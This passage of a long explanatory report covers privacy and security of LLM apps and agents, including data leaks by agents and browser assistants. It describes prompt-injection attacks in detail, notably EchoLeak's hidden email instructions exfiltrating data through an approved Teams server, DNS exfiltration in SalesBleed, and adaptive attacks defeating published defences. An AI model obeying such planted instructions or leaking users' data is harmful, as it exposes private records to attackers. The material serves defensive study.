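If several sentences applied to the same data, the program kept the label most favourable to the developer. It counted clear and vague disclosures as consistent with the policy and the other three labels as inconsistent.

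Two reviewers checked the results for 625 pieces of data from 113 Actions and agreed with 87.4% of them. The program caught nearly all the real inconsistencies, but about 13% of those it reported were false alarms. In one case it failed to match a request for "gender" to a policy that mentioned the user's "sex".

By this measure, only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered everything they collected. The paper's abstract describes these Actions as "clearly disclosing" their practices, but the count includes vague disclosures, so the share with fully clear policies must be lower. However, the false alarms also reduced the count, since a single one was enough to disqualify an Action. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight. Almost half of the Actions had policies that covered more than half of the data they collected.

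Some developers had clearly not written a policy. Nearly 39% of the policies appeared more than once. Among the most repeated ones, a third belonged to other services such as GitHub or Google, 27% were empty and 5% were OpenAI's own. A few links led to a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records who has opened a page.

### Data requested, kept and inferred

An Action's specification lists the data fields the Action can request. A researcher who reads it can't tell whether ChatGPT filled in those fields, whether the developer stored the data, or who, if anyone, bought it. The specification also doesn't list what a developer could infer from the data. For example, the developer of an Action that never asks for the user's age may infer it from a question about retirement.

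Researchers who study phone apps partly address this problem by monitoring what an app sends. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, examines app permissions, searches for tracking code, and records network traffic. All 25 apps in its code search contained at least one tracker. Several apps had assured users that their data was private, but the study found that many of these claims did not match what the apps did.

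Custom GPTs can't be checked the same way, because OpenAI's servers contact the Action's server directly and the traffic never passes through the researcher's computer. MCP servers are somewhat easier to audit because the code of many of them is public. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) traces how private data could travel through the code of 10,655 MCP servers and finds that data could leak in 12.4% of them, but it doesn't observe actual leaks. *Ads for Agents* (2026) sends test queries to live servers and looks for advertising in the replies. None of these methods can show what a developer does with data after receiving it.

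### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that even complete and honest privacy policies would not protect people, because relying on policies assumes that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. Users of custom GPTs could hardly do this. OpenAI's interface didn't show which Actions a GPT contained, so users didn't know whose policies to read.

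Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, had proposed a different standard in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She was writing about surveillance in public, including closed-circuit television and shops' loyalty cards. Theories that protect only secret or intimate information offer little help there. On her account, privacy means that information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with their employer.

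Researchers usually describe an information flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is passed). According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow is acceptable only if all five fit the norms of the setting.

The IsolateGPT paper uses a symptom checker and a travel app as examples. A user tells the symptom checker about seizures that began after a change of medication. A week later, the user asks the same assistant to book a flight, and the assistant sends information about the seizures to the travel app.

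| Feature | Symptom checker | Travel app |
|---|---|---|
| Person described | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant, from memory |
| Recipient | A health service | A travel company |
| Information | Seizures and medication | Seizures and medication |
| Terms | In confidence, for medical advice | To book a seat |

The flow to the travel app breaks the norms of the medical setting, even though there is no attacker and the travel company may have mentioned health data in its privacy policy. If the user asks the airline to have medical help ready, some sharing becomes appropriate because the airline needs to know about the seizures, though probably not the medication history. A phone-style permission for "health data" would allow both flows or neither. Labels that stay attached to the data could stop the unwanted flow, but someone would first have to decide what the labels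 permit.

Memory makes such mistakes easier because the assistant can bring up something the user never mentioned in the current conversation. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of chatbot memory. Saved memories are facts the user asked the chatbot to keep, and the user can view and delete them. The system infers reference memories from past chats. Users can turn off either kind, but someone who leaves reference memory on may not know that it includes the seizures. *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test, CIMemories, in which researchers gave invented user profiles and various tasks to models with memory. The models often disclosed sensitive details where they did not belong.

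### Testing agents against privacy norms

Early tests of contextual integrity asked models to judge written scenarios. Later tests have observed what agents do, because a model that judges a scenario correctly may still send an inappropriate email. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and travel tasks in working copies of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Expedia. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a background check among the recruiter's documents and includes it in the message.

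For each task, the researchers listed information that the agent should not give to particular people. They had a language model judge each item in the role of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic, and someone who rarely worries about it, and kept the item only if all three objected to sharing it. They also checked the list against the relevant privacy law and made sure that an agent could finish the task without disclosing anything on the list. The agents saw neither the list nor the law. Their instructions never asked for protected information, but many encouraged oversharing, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing.

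Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the lowest leak rate, leaking something in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Google's agent toolkit, had the highest, at 94.4%. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the leaks did not come from a general lack of ability. The software around the model also affected the leak rate. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an agent that works with several companies' models. When the researchers repeated each task five times, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of them.

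The agents were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter for card numbers would therefore miss most of what they disclosed.

Guo and colleagues tested every candidate task on an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only those on which it leaked, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary office work. The comparison between agents is more informative than the absolute numbers. Language models wrote most of the norms and judged the results, although the researchers report that human reviewers largely agreed with the models.

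The test provides little evidence about memory because every task starts afresh. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reviewed earlier work and found no benchmark that follows one agent through a series of tasks while its surroundings change. Those surroundings can affect what an agent discloses. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents disclosed more after they saw other agents doing so.

### Tracking by browser assistants and chatbot websites

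Traffic recording, which fails for custom GPTs, works well for AI assistants installed as browser extensions, because their traffic starts on the user's own computer. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular assistants of this kind. They routed a laptop's traffic through a program that could decrypt and record it. Then they opened 20 websites, half of them private, such as a health portal and an email account, and asked each assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it.

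Several assistants sent medical and student records to their developers' servers. Merlin, which had a million installations, also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax page. It also passed users' questions to Google Analytics. Harpa sent health records and private messages to its developer's server, although the developer had stated in the Chrome store that it did not collect user data.

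The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of users. They posed as a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who loved horses. After revealing these facts through searches, they asked each assistant yes-or-no questions about him. Four assistants showed that they had picked up all five attributes and also used them in a new browser tab. The evidence is weaker for two of the four, Monica and Sider, because they answered yes to some of the questions even without clues.

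Vekaria and colleagues report no fixes by the vendors, but two assistants already had safer designs. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to the company's server, which then fetched the page. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it could not access private pages. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website.

Chatbot websites have a related problem. Many use the same advertising and analytics scripts as online shops. These scripts routinely record the page title, which in a shop might be the name of a product. Chatbots often put a short summary of the conversation there, so the scripts collect the subject of the chat even though no one designed them to. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) examined 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose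 chatbots that leaked conversation content, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address.

Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots, and 17 shared some information with outside companies, most often the conversation's web address. Three sent readable text from both sides of the chat to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Private modes, where available, substantially reduced the tracking.

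Even these recordings only show data travelling as far as the chatbot company's server. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send analytics data to an address on its own domain, which they classify as first-party. OpenAI could forward such data to another company without an outside researcher seeing it.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Someone who can watch network traffic but not decrypt it may still learn what a conversation is about. Security researchers have long known that the sizes and timing of encrypted messages can reveal which website a person is visiting. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft applied this idea to chatbots.

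Chatbots usually send an answer a few characters at a time, as the model writes it. Encryption hides the characters but not their number, because each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can therefore record the length of each piece and the pauses between pieces, and answers on the same subject tend to produce similar sequences.

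The researchers collected answers from 28 models to 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the traffic alone. For 17 models, it scored above 98% on a measure of how well it finds the target conversations without raising false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier could pick out at least a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is shaky, as they partly acknowledge. A sample of fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions is too small to show that false alarms would stay that rare, and 100 versions of one question are easier to detect than a broad topic such as politics or health.

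Providers can add text of random length to each piece, send several words together, or mix in dummy messages. Each method weakened the attack but did not stop it. Random padding lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, and the researchers judged that this was probably enough to make the attack impractical for now. Dummy messages doubled or tripled the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied when the paper appeared in November.

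## EchoLeak: filtering and sanitising input and output

Most of the leaks in the previous section sent data to companies whose software the user had chosen. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a stranger take a company's data by emailing one of its employees, who didn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had protected Copilot with two methods that web developers have long used against hostile text. Filtering rejects text that looks dangerous, while sanitising removes or neutralises the dangerous parts and keeps the rest. Copilot filtered the emails the model read and sanitised the answers it wrote, but EchoLeak got past both.

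### How one email got past four controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the user's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal websites, and copies whatever looks relevant into the context window. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, so the documents it searches include text written by outsiders.

Aim Labs, a research group now called Cato AI Labs, found the flaw. Its head, Ravia (2025), explains the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, so an email about one subject comes up only when the user asks about it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email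 with sections on employee onboarding, leave of absence and other office matters, and repeated their instructions in every section. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and add it to the end of a web address. Anyone who controls the server at that address can read the information when a request arrives. Four controls should have prevented this or alerted the user.

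| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | It missed some less common ways of writing a link |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser loading images from unapproved servers | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from any address |
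| Source references | Show which documents Copilot had used | The email asked the reader not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out |

An injection classifier is a model trained to tell attacks from ordinary text. Ravia blames the failure of Microsoft's classifier partly on a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would help only up to a point, because ordinary work emails also often ask employees to look something up and send it somewhere. A classifier strict enough to stop every attack worded like this would also block many legitimate emails.

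The link filter had a more conventional bug. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark links and images. Markdown allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some that the chat window recognised. The user would still have had to click an ordinary link, so the researchers had Copilot write an image instead, which browsers load automatically.

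A website's content security policy lists the servers from which the browser may load a page's resources. Copilot's list for images had roughly 30 entries, most of them Microsoft's own. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked direct requests to it. The researchers looked through the approved servers for one that would forward a request. They found a SharePoint service that did so only if the victim first accepted an invitation, and then a Teams service that had no such condition. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams forwarded the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.

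The browser enforced the policy correctly, but it can only check which server a request goes to, not what that server does next. Every server the policy allowed was therefore part of Copilot's trusted computing base, even if its developers had never considered Copilot.

A content security policy also doesn't block requests that come from outside the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer.

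### What Microsoft fixed

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, as Information Security Buzz reported, so customers had nothing to install. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, the public learned of it on 11 June, when the flaw was entered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

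Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a victim's network records would have shown only a request to a Microsoft address. Ravia's team knew of no customer setting or change in user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened in EchoLeak. His rule is that an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use data from inside it. He compares the model to a program that runs with more privileges than the person who started it, which is again the confused deputy problem. The rule has an advantage over a classifier because it depends on where text came from, which an attacker can't disguise by rewording. It is harder to enforce, since the software has to keep track of sources after the model has read everything together. Ravia's group also had a commercial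 interest in the idea because it had developed a product to detect such violations.

### How websites stopped injection attacks

Web developers faced hostile text long before language models existed. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types as a name into a database command, between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database will treat the rest of the input as part of the command. This is SQL injection, and an attacker can use it to read or change the whole database.

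A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The developer first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database interprets the command before it receives the name. Whatever characters the name contains, even a complete database command, the database only searches for a customer with that name.

Cross-site scripting uses a visitor's text to attack other visitors. Someone posts a comment containing a small program, the site puts the comment on its page, and other people's browsers run the program as though the site had written it. Websites prevent this mainly by escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that make the browser display them. For example, "<" starts a command in a web page, so the site replaces it with a code for a visible "<". This works because the language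 of web pages has only a few special characters, which the developer can list.

The content security policy is partly a backup for when developers forget to escape text. It lets a browser refuse to run a program from an unlisted source even if the program is already on the page. In Copilot's case, the policy had to provide most of the protection once the other controls had failed.

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that safe methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. SQL injection is now rare on websites.

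### Why a context window has no prepared statement

David C's December 2025 article warns developers not to expect prompt injection to follow the same course, because a model doesn't process instructions and data separately. A database determines what a command does before it processes the customer's name, but any text in a model's input, including the last line of a stranger's email, can affect what the model does.

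Chat systems mark where the user's message and any retrieved document begin, but the markers are in the same sequence as everything else, and the model responds to them only because of its training. Escaping doesn't work either, because English has no special character that turns a statement into an instruction. The same sentence, "Please send Anna the figures", could be the user's request, a line from a colleague's old email, or an attack.

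Some tasks also require the model to act on what it reads. Someone who asks Copilot to deal with their inbox wants it to respond to the requests in the emails. Even a narrower task leaves room for manipulation. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. If the recruiter's software accepted only a number from the model, the hidden text could not make the software send emails or delete files, but it could still raise the candidate's score.

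David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. The article recommends logging the model's tool calls and investigating failed ones, since an attacker will probably need several tries. It also says that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

The architecture explains why a model cannot guarantee that it will resist attacks, but a model could still learn to resist nearly every attack in practice. Researchers have tried many ways to achieve this, and the results depend heavily on how hard they try to break their own defences.

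### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing against a fixed collection of old attacks or weak automated ones.

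Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence. An attack of this kind runs in a loop. It proposes some text, scores how close the text came to working, keeps the best candidates and uses them to write the next batch. They used four versions:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
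- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates and ask a model to vary the most successful ones.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 participants in an online competition.

| Approach | Defence | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
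| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. The old attacks in a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text from untrusted text. The search attack got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious action as a step the model had to take before it could complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

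StruQ, short for structured queries, is the closest of the 12 to a prepared statement. It keeps the instructions and the data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions. In the successful attacks, the data part often contained text imitating a message from the system. This wouldn't work against a prepared statement, because the database doesn't parse values such as a customer's name as commands.

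MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the same documents. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the documents and not from the user. The attack that defeated MELON told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise. The model then followed them only in the first run, so MELON did not detect the attack.

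The attackers behind these success rates had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of classifiers they could see the classifier's score after each try, which Microsoft wouldn't show a stranger. A 95% rate also counts attacks that were refined over repeated attempts, so it doesn't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would get through. The defences faced different tests, so PIGuard's 71% is a poor reason to prefer it. But when a defence stops 99% of old attacks and fewer than 5% of new ones, the 99% plainly reflects the weakness of the old attacks more than the strength of the defence.

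In a subset of the tests, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for classifiers, which are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

### What a 99% filter is worth

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker makes 100 independent ones. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

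1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts reaches the same figure after 1,000 tries. When the failure rate is small, the result depends almost entirely on that rate multiplied by the number of attempts, and another email costs the attacker almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others. Real attacks break this assumption, so 63% can be too high or too low. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one email 100 times is no better than sending it once. If the attacker learns from each failure and rewrites the email, later attempts are more likely to work. The 99% is also an average over a test set, and an attacker can write something that isn't in it.

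Shared filters also create the risk that one attack succeeds everywhere. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 100 companies that use the same product, and each company has a 1% chance of being breached. The attacker breaks into one company on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the filter treats the email identically everywhere, there is a 99% chance that every company is safe and a 1% chance that the attacker gets into all 100. A flaw in a product as widely used as Copilot is closer to this case than to independent outcomes.

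Adding another filter helps less than multiplying the filters' miss rates would imply, because an email that reads like routine office business can fool more than one. Two filters that each stop 99% of attempts would together let through only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined.

### The case for trained robustness

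Nasr and colleagues ran MELON on Llama-3.3-70B and Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both well behind the models of late 2026. They also noted that defensive training, despite its poor record, had helped in earlier work on image recognition. Training on a fixed set of attacks had failed there, but models became meaningfully more robust when researchers kept generating new attacks against them during training.

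OpenAI now does something similar with language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models through self-play, in which a system competes against an opponent that improves along with it. OpenAI uses the attacks it finds to make new models more robust. The company says its latest models do so well on the usual robustness tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

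According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on resisting direct injection and 97.13% on resisting indirect injection, the kind that EchoLeak used. If the model had a 97.13% chance of stopping each independent attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries and a 95% chance in 100. The attacker's real chances could be better or worse, because a few attacks might work every time and the rest never.

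Those who favour training can reasonably say that this matters a great deal. Most attackers cannot see a model's internal scores, and someone who leaves hostile text on a web page may never learn whether it worked. A model that resists 97% of such text protects many users, and defenders may notice an attack from its failed attempts. Training can also block some kinds of attack entirely, as it seems to have done for instructions hidden in the structured data that ChatGPT apps return.

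However, an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on their own account until something works. Nasr and colleagues found high scores on familiar tests misleading, and OpenAI built GPT-Red because it needed stronger attacks. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's test of models doing office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model's apparent resistance to the other benchmarks is good evidence of progress, but the result also shows that a better test can reveal weaknesses in a model with perfect scores on existing ones.

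Trained robustness is therefore worth having wherever a failure would be tolerable, because it stops careless attacks and makes determined ones harder. But a company deciding whether an assistant may read both strangers' emails and its merger plans has to consider the determined attacks, and demand for them seems to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026.

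### What a patch repairs

EchoLeak wasn't the first flaw of its kind in Copilot. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot collect data from the victim's inbox and hide it in a link (*Trust No AI*, 2024). The attack required the victim to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In June 2026 the security company Varonis combined three bugs into another one-click attack, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*.

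On 3 December 2026, the group that had discovered EchoLeak published three more attacks that needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak in the same product. All three began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) explains that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Copilot was supposed to run code in a sandbox without outside network access, but that restriction failed. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind the three attacks between September and November, and the researchers knew of no victims. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports their conclusion that "too little progress has been made".

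Salesforce's record shows more clearly what vendors repair. Its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Many companies also have a Salesforce form on their website for potential customers' details, and whatever a visitor types goes straight into those records. An attacker can therefore type instructions into the form and wait for an agent to read them.

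Noma Security reported the first of these attacks, ForcedLeak, in July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce's content security policy still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Willison (2025) describes how the researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected its list of trusted domains and added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops agents from creating links to unapproved addresses.

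OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that in April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, showed that attackers could still use public forms to extract data from Agentforce, and also from Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft had patched the Copilot Studio flaw that January, but the patch didn't completely stop the leak, according to Claw Times. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". It also made agents ask a person for confirmation by default before taking actions by email.

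Five months later, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, which used the same type of web form and got past Trusted URLs. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the data left through the domain name system, which computers use to look up the numerical address for a website's name. An attacker who owns a domain can receive stolen text through the lookup itself if the text is part of the name. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce closed this route on 18 August.

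Each of these repairs was useful, and every customer could get it at once because the software runs on the vendor's servers. But while fixing an SQL injection flaw with a prepared statement protects that query from any input, Salesforce's patches for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed blocked only particular routes for leaking data. The agent still read text from strangers alongside private records. Such a patch works until someone finds another route, which took about a year for Trusted URLs.

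This may also explain why vendors treat similar reports so differently. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a vulnerability number and a severity score, while OpenAI rejected the report about the hotel search in Osaka as a model behaviour issue. EchoLeak involved a faulty link filter and a server that forwarded requests, both of which engineers could fix in the usual way. A complete fix is much harder to define when the only fault is that the model relied on the text it read.

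The confirmation step that Salesforce added in April is a different sort of repair, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But it covered only actions by email, and SalesBleed didn't need to send an email. The Zenity researchers asked the agent for company names and deal sizes, but noted that they could have requested anything its query tool could reach. Giving the agent access to fewer records would have reduced the loss, however the data got out.

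## IsolateGPT and ACE: isolating apps from one another

Phones and browsers apply least privilege to whole programs. Their designers assume that some apps and web pages will be malicious, so they keep each one from accessing the others' data. Iqbal and colleagues called for this kind of isolation on LLM platforms in 2023, and two research systems, IsolateGPT and ACE, later tried to provide it.

### How phones and browsers separate programs

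An operating system runs programs as processes, each with its own memory that other processes can't normally read. Android's *Application Sandbox* describes how Android also gives every app a separate user ID, as if each app were a different person sharing the device, and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation, so an app can't read another app's data or dial the phone without permission, no matter how its developer wrote it.

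Browser makers at first relied on access rules such as the same-origin policy, which restricts what one site's page can read from another. According to Wu and colleagues, who built IsolateGPT, these rules proved inadequate, and browsers then began to isolate processes as well. Chrome's Site Isolation puts pages from different sites in different processes. If a malicious page exploits a bug and takes over its own process, the page from the user's bank is still in another process's memory. This protection slows the browser down. In Gazelle, an early research browser that isolated sites, it added nearly 44% overhead to loading a website.

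LLM platforms load all apps into one context window, without isolating them, so that the model can choose among them and copy data between them. This also lets any app's text influence how the model uses the others.

### What a plain sandbox would break

Wu and colleagues point out that sealing each app in its own sandbox would cut it off from the context it needs. A flight app would not have the passport number that the user gave the assistant last month. If the user asked for a flight "to the conference", the app would not have access to yesterday's conversation, in which the user named the city. A sealed email app could not get an attachment from the drive app, or even detect that the assistant had a drive app.

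Phone apps communicate through fixed interfaces, but LLM apps communicate in ordinary language, so a message from one app may contain instructions for the model that runs another. IsolateGPT therefore has to let isolated apps exchange some information while limiting what an attacker can do with it.

### A hub and its spokes

IsolateGPT has a trusted central component, the hub, which serves as the kernel. Each app runs in a separate process called a spoke, with its own copy of the language model and its own memory. The hub has a model for planning and a memory of the user's conversations. The hub and each spoke also contain an operator, which is ordinary code that passes messages. Wu and colleagues kept models out of the operators so that nobody could manipulate the operators with clever wording.

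A request to email John the annual report would go through these steps:

1. The hub's model reads the request, the earlier conversation and the app descriptions. It picks the email app for the job and the drive app as a helper.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The model in the email spoke plans the work and finds that it needs a file. Its operator asks the hub for a function that retrieves files.
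4. The hub returns the format for such a request, with a temporary identifier in place of the drive app's name.
5. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub shows it to the user and, if the user agrees, passes it to the drive spoke. The reply comes back the same way.
6. The hub asks the user once more before the email goes out, because nobody can undo sending it.

The operators discard any message in the wrong format. They can check a date or a number automatically, but not a sentence, so the user has to screen free text. To help the user, the hub compares each request with its own plan and adds a warning to the permission dialog if the request is unexpected, such as an email app asking for the drive app. Users can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but irreversible actions such as purchases can't be given permanent permission.

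Wu and colleagues aimed to stop an attack on one app from spreading to others. They did not try to protect an app from what it reads, so a hostile email may still take over the email spoke.

### Two ride apps, one of them dishonest

To test the design, Wu and colleagues wrote two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. The user asks for the cheaper ride, but Quick Ride contains an instruction to add $10 to whatever fare Metro Hail reports. If Metro Hail charged $20 and Quick Ride $25, the user would see fares of $30 and $25 and choose Quick Ride, even though it costs $5 more.

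The attack worked on VanillaGPT, which Wu and colleagues built for comparison, with the same features as IsolateGPT but no isolation. One model read both apps' instructions and raised Metro Hail's fare as instructed. In IsolateGPT, only the model in Quick Ride's spoke read the instruction, and that model never handled Metro Hail's fare. Neither app needed data from the other, so the hub did not let them communicate. It gathered the two fares in an empty spoke, which has a model but no app, and compared them there.

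Isolation also helped when no app was malicious. Wu and colleagues installed a fiction-writing app that told the model to treat every request as a story, and a medical app that told it to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and persistent pain, VanillaGPT mixed possible diagnoses with a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue. IsolateGPT ran only the medical app. In another test, IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before telling a travel app about their heart surgery and asthma. The user refused, which withheld their name as well as their medical history, so the travel app had to ask for the passenger's details.

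### What isolation stopped and what it cost

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues used *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In each of its 1,054 cases, the user's request requires one of 17 ordinary apps, and the app's reply contains an instruction to use one or more of 52 apps that serve the attacker. Following the instruction would harm the user directly in 510 cases and steal data in 544. Wu and colleagues added 544 attacks on data in the system's own memory.

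Attacks on VanillaGPT succeeded in 20.2% of cases. GPT-4, the model behind both systems, often detected the attack and ignored it. Attempts to steal app data succeeded more often, in 33% to 36% of cases. They required the attacker to compromise two apps in turn, and when the first step worked, the second worked about 80% of the time.

In the IsolateGPT experiment, no attack could reach another app or the hub's data without triggering a permission request. These requests appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning. Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse any request with a warning, but did not test this on people, who tend to approve prompts carelessly when they see many.

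IsolateGPT was as accurate as VanillaGPT on tasks that involved apps. When apps had to work together, for example, both gave the right final answer 95% of the time. These tasks were fairly artificial; one set used 26 apps, each of which typed a single letter of the alphabet.

The overhead was under 30% for 78 of 103 queries (75.73%). This figure makes the overhead look lower than it would if more queries had used several apps, because 62 of them needed one app or none.

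| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT (seconds) | IsolateGPT (seconds) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |
| Apps that work together | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |

Queries with several apps, which most need isolation, took roughly twice as long. Most of the extra time went on planning and on retrieving the user's data from memory. Wu and colleagues started every spoke from scratch, so a system in regular use should be faster. But their test program granted every permission instantly, which a person would not. They also measured cost on a tenth of the queries and found that IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

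### The hub becomes the target

Li and colleagues, who built ACE, repeated the ride-fare example and got Quick Ride to inflate Metro Hail's price in IsolateGPT after all. They put the instruction in the fare information that Quick Ride returned. The model in Quick Ride's spoke repeated the text word for word, and the hub's model read it while working out the next step. The hub then gave the user an inflated fare for Metro Hail.

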